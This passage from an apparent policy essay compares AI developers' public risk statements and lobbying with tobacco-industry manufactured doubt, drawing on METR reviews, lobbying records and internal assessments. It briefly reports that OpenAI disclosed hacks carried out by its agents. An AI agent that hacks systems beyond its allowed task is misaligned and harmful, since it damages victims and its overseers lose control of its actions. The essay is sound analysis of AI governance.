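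McCoy also said that Exxon would support a real bill if someone introduced one (Axios, *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace*, 2021). Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, said the company was shocked by the interviews and stood by its climate commitments. Negin (2021) replies that ExxonMobil had given millions of dollars to lawmakers who opposed the tax. But companies give to lawmakers for many reasons, and a secret recording of one lobbyist is weaker evidence than a company's own files. The recording makes cynicism plausible but doesn't prove it was Exxon's policy.

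AI developers' actions on bills that might pass are better evidence of their position than their general support for regulation. Anthropic's support for California's safety law counts in its favour, while its October draft of a federal bill counts against it. According to The Decoder, the company said in June that Congress should override state law only with federal rules at least as strict. Safety advocates objected to what the draft would do to state laws, while Sacks objected to the burden on startups. Both objections could be right, and a bill that weakened the strictest rules while burdening small companies would be consistent with either regulatory capture or careless drafting.

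Voluntary promises deserve similar scrutiny. Gilmore and colleagues describe how cigarette companies quietly got round their voluntary marketing codes and ran youth smoking prevention programmes whose real purpose was to fight regulation. The AI developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. If they later cite it as a reason not to legislate, the tobacco comparison will look much stronger. So far Amodei has done the opposite, writing that only a law can make every company comply.

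### Findings that would settle the disagreement

Three kinds of evidence could show whether developers play down AI risk, exaggerate it or simply disagree with their critics.

| Question | They play it down | They exaggerate it | Experts honestly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do private assessments compare with public ones? | More worried in private | Less worried in private | About the same |
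| Which results stay unpublished? | Mostly alarming ones | Mostly reassuring ones | No clear pattern |
| What do outsiders with full access conclude? | The risk is higher than the company says | The risk is lower | They disagree with one another |

The little evidence available on AI companies' private assessments leans towards the companies playing down the risks in public. Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research was closer to a doubling than its public statement suggested. VandeHei and Allen cite a report by their colleague Madison Mills that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. Amodei has confirmed some of Mills's reporting, but employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than those who don't.

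Better evidence could take years to appear. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, which compared Philip Morris's internal files with its public statements around 2000, came out in 2018. AI companies' lawyers may also keep the most worrying assessments from being written down. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) as a case in which a company's internal discussion of a risk helped its opponents in court. Reassuring files would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than alarming files would be of danger.

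Unpublished results can expose exaggeration as well as denial. A developer that wanted to look powerful could publish the one test in which its model helped design a weapon and leave out the nine in which it failed. Registering every test in advance would help expose selective publication of either kind. OpenAI did disclose its agents' hacks, which were bad publicity, but the victims might have disclosed them anyway.

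METR's reviews come closest to a test of what outsiders conclude. METR criticized Anthropic's evidence and monitoring, which fits a company playing down risk better than one exaggerating it. But METR agreed that the risk was low, and it is one evaluator judging one company. An evaluator chosen by the company may also be too agreeable. Anthropic's June framework proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop developers from seeking out a lenient one.

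If developers turn out to be exaggerating AI's dangers, their lobbying could show why. A company that wanted to distract people would support laws on catastrophic risks while opposing laws on discrimination or children's safety. One that wanted to exclude competitors would support rules that small companies couldn't follow and oppose exemptions for them.

The time available affects how much harm a mistake would do. The cigarette companies could keep a dispute going for forty years while scientists counted the deaths. Writing for a group of AI forecasters, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making superhuman AI safe would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an immediate pause and an international agreement. Amodei seems to think that careful companies and domestic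 rules could make the risk very small.

If independent measurements show AI rapidly speeding up its own development, a company could avoid meaningful rules by keeping regulators uncertain for only a year or two. Manufactured doubt would then be a more urgent worry than it ever was with tobacco. If progress slows, researchers will have time to collect the cases that Narayanan and Kapoor say are missing. Several years of much more capable models without serious incidents would support Sacks's claim that the fear was a panic. A shortage of time doesn't show that anyone is acting in bad faith, though, because honest sceptics can also delay a rule until it is too late.

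### Calling dissent "manufactured"

Casper and colleagues end with a remark by S. J. Green, the former BAT scientist, as does Hiscott's *Smokescreen* (2025). Green wrote that a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for delay and "usually the first reaction of the guilty". He had seen this from inside a cigarette company, but applying his rule to everyone is dangerous. A careful doctor who asked for more evidence about smoking in 1950 would have looked guilty under it, and so would Narayanan and Kapoor today.

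The experiments on alleged conflicts of interest suggest that the accusation can also work whether or not it is true. Someone who says that a critic works for the industry, or that a safety researcher works for frightened donors, can discredit that person's argument without addressing it.

Discouraging dissent matters more for AI than it did for smoking after 1964, when scientists knew that smoking caused disease and lost little by ignoring the Tobacco Institute. Scientists have not settled the question of catastrophic AI risk, so the dissenters may turn out to be right. A young researcher who finds that a model is less dangerous than people feared might not publish, to avoid looking like an apologist for the company. The published research would then exaggerate the danger, as it would if a company had deliberately hidden the reassuring results.

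Critics should therefore have some evidence of intent before they call doubt manufactured, such as a private assessment that contradicts a public one. Without it, they can still report a missing affiliation or an unpublished test and then respond to the argument. Casper and colleagues come close to this standard when they name the five researchers with unlisted company ties but warn readers not to take a "one-dimensional view" of everyone who asks for more evidence.
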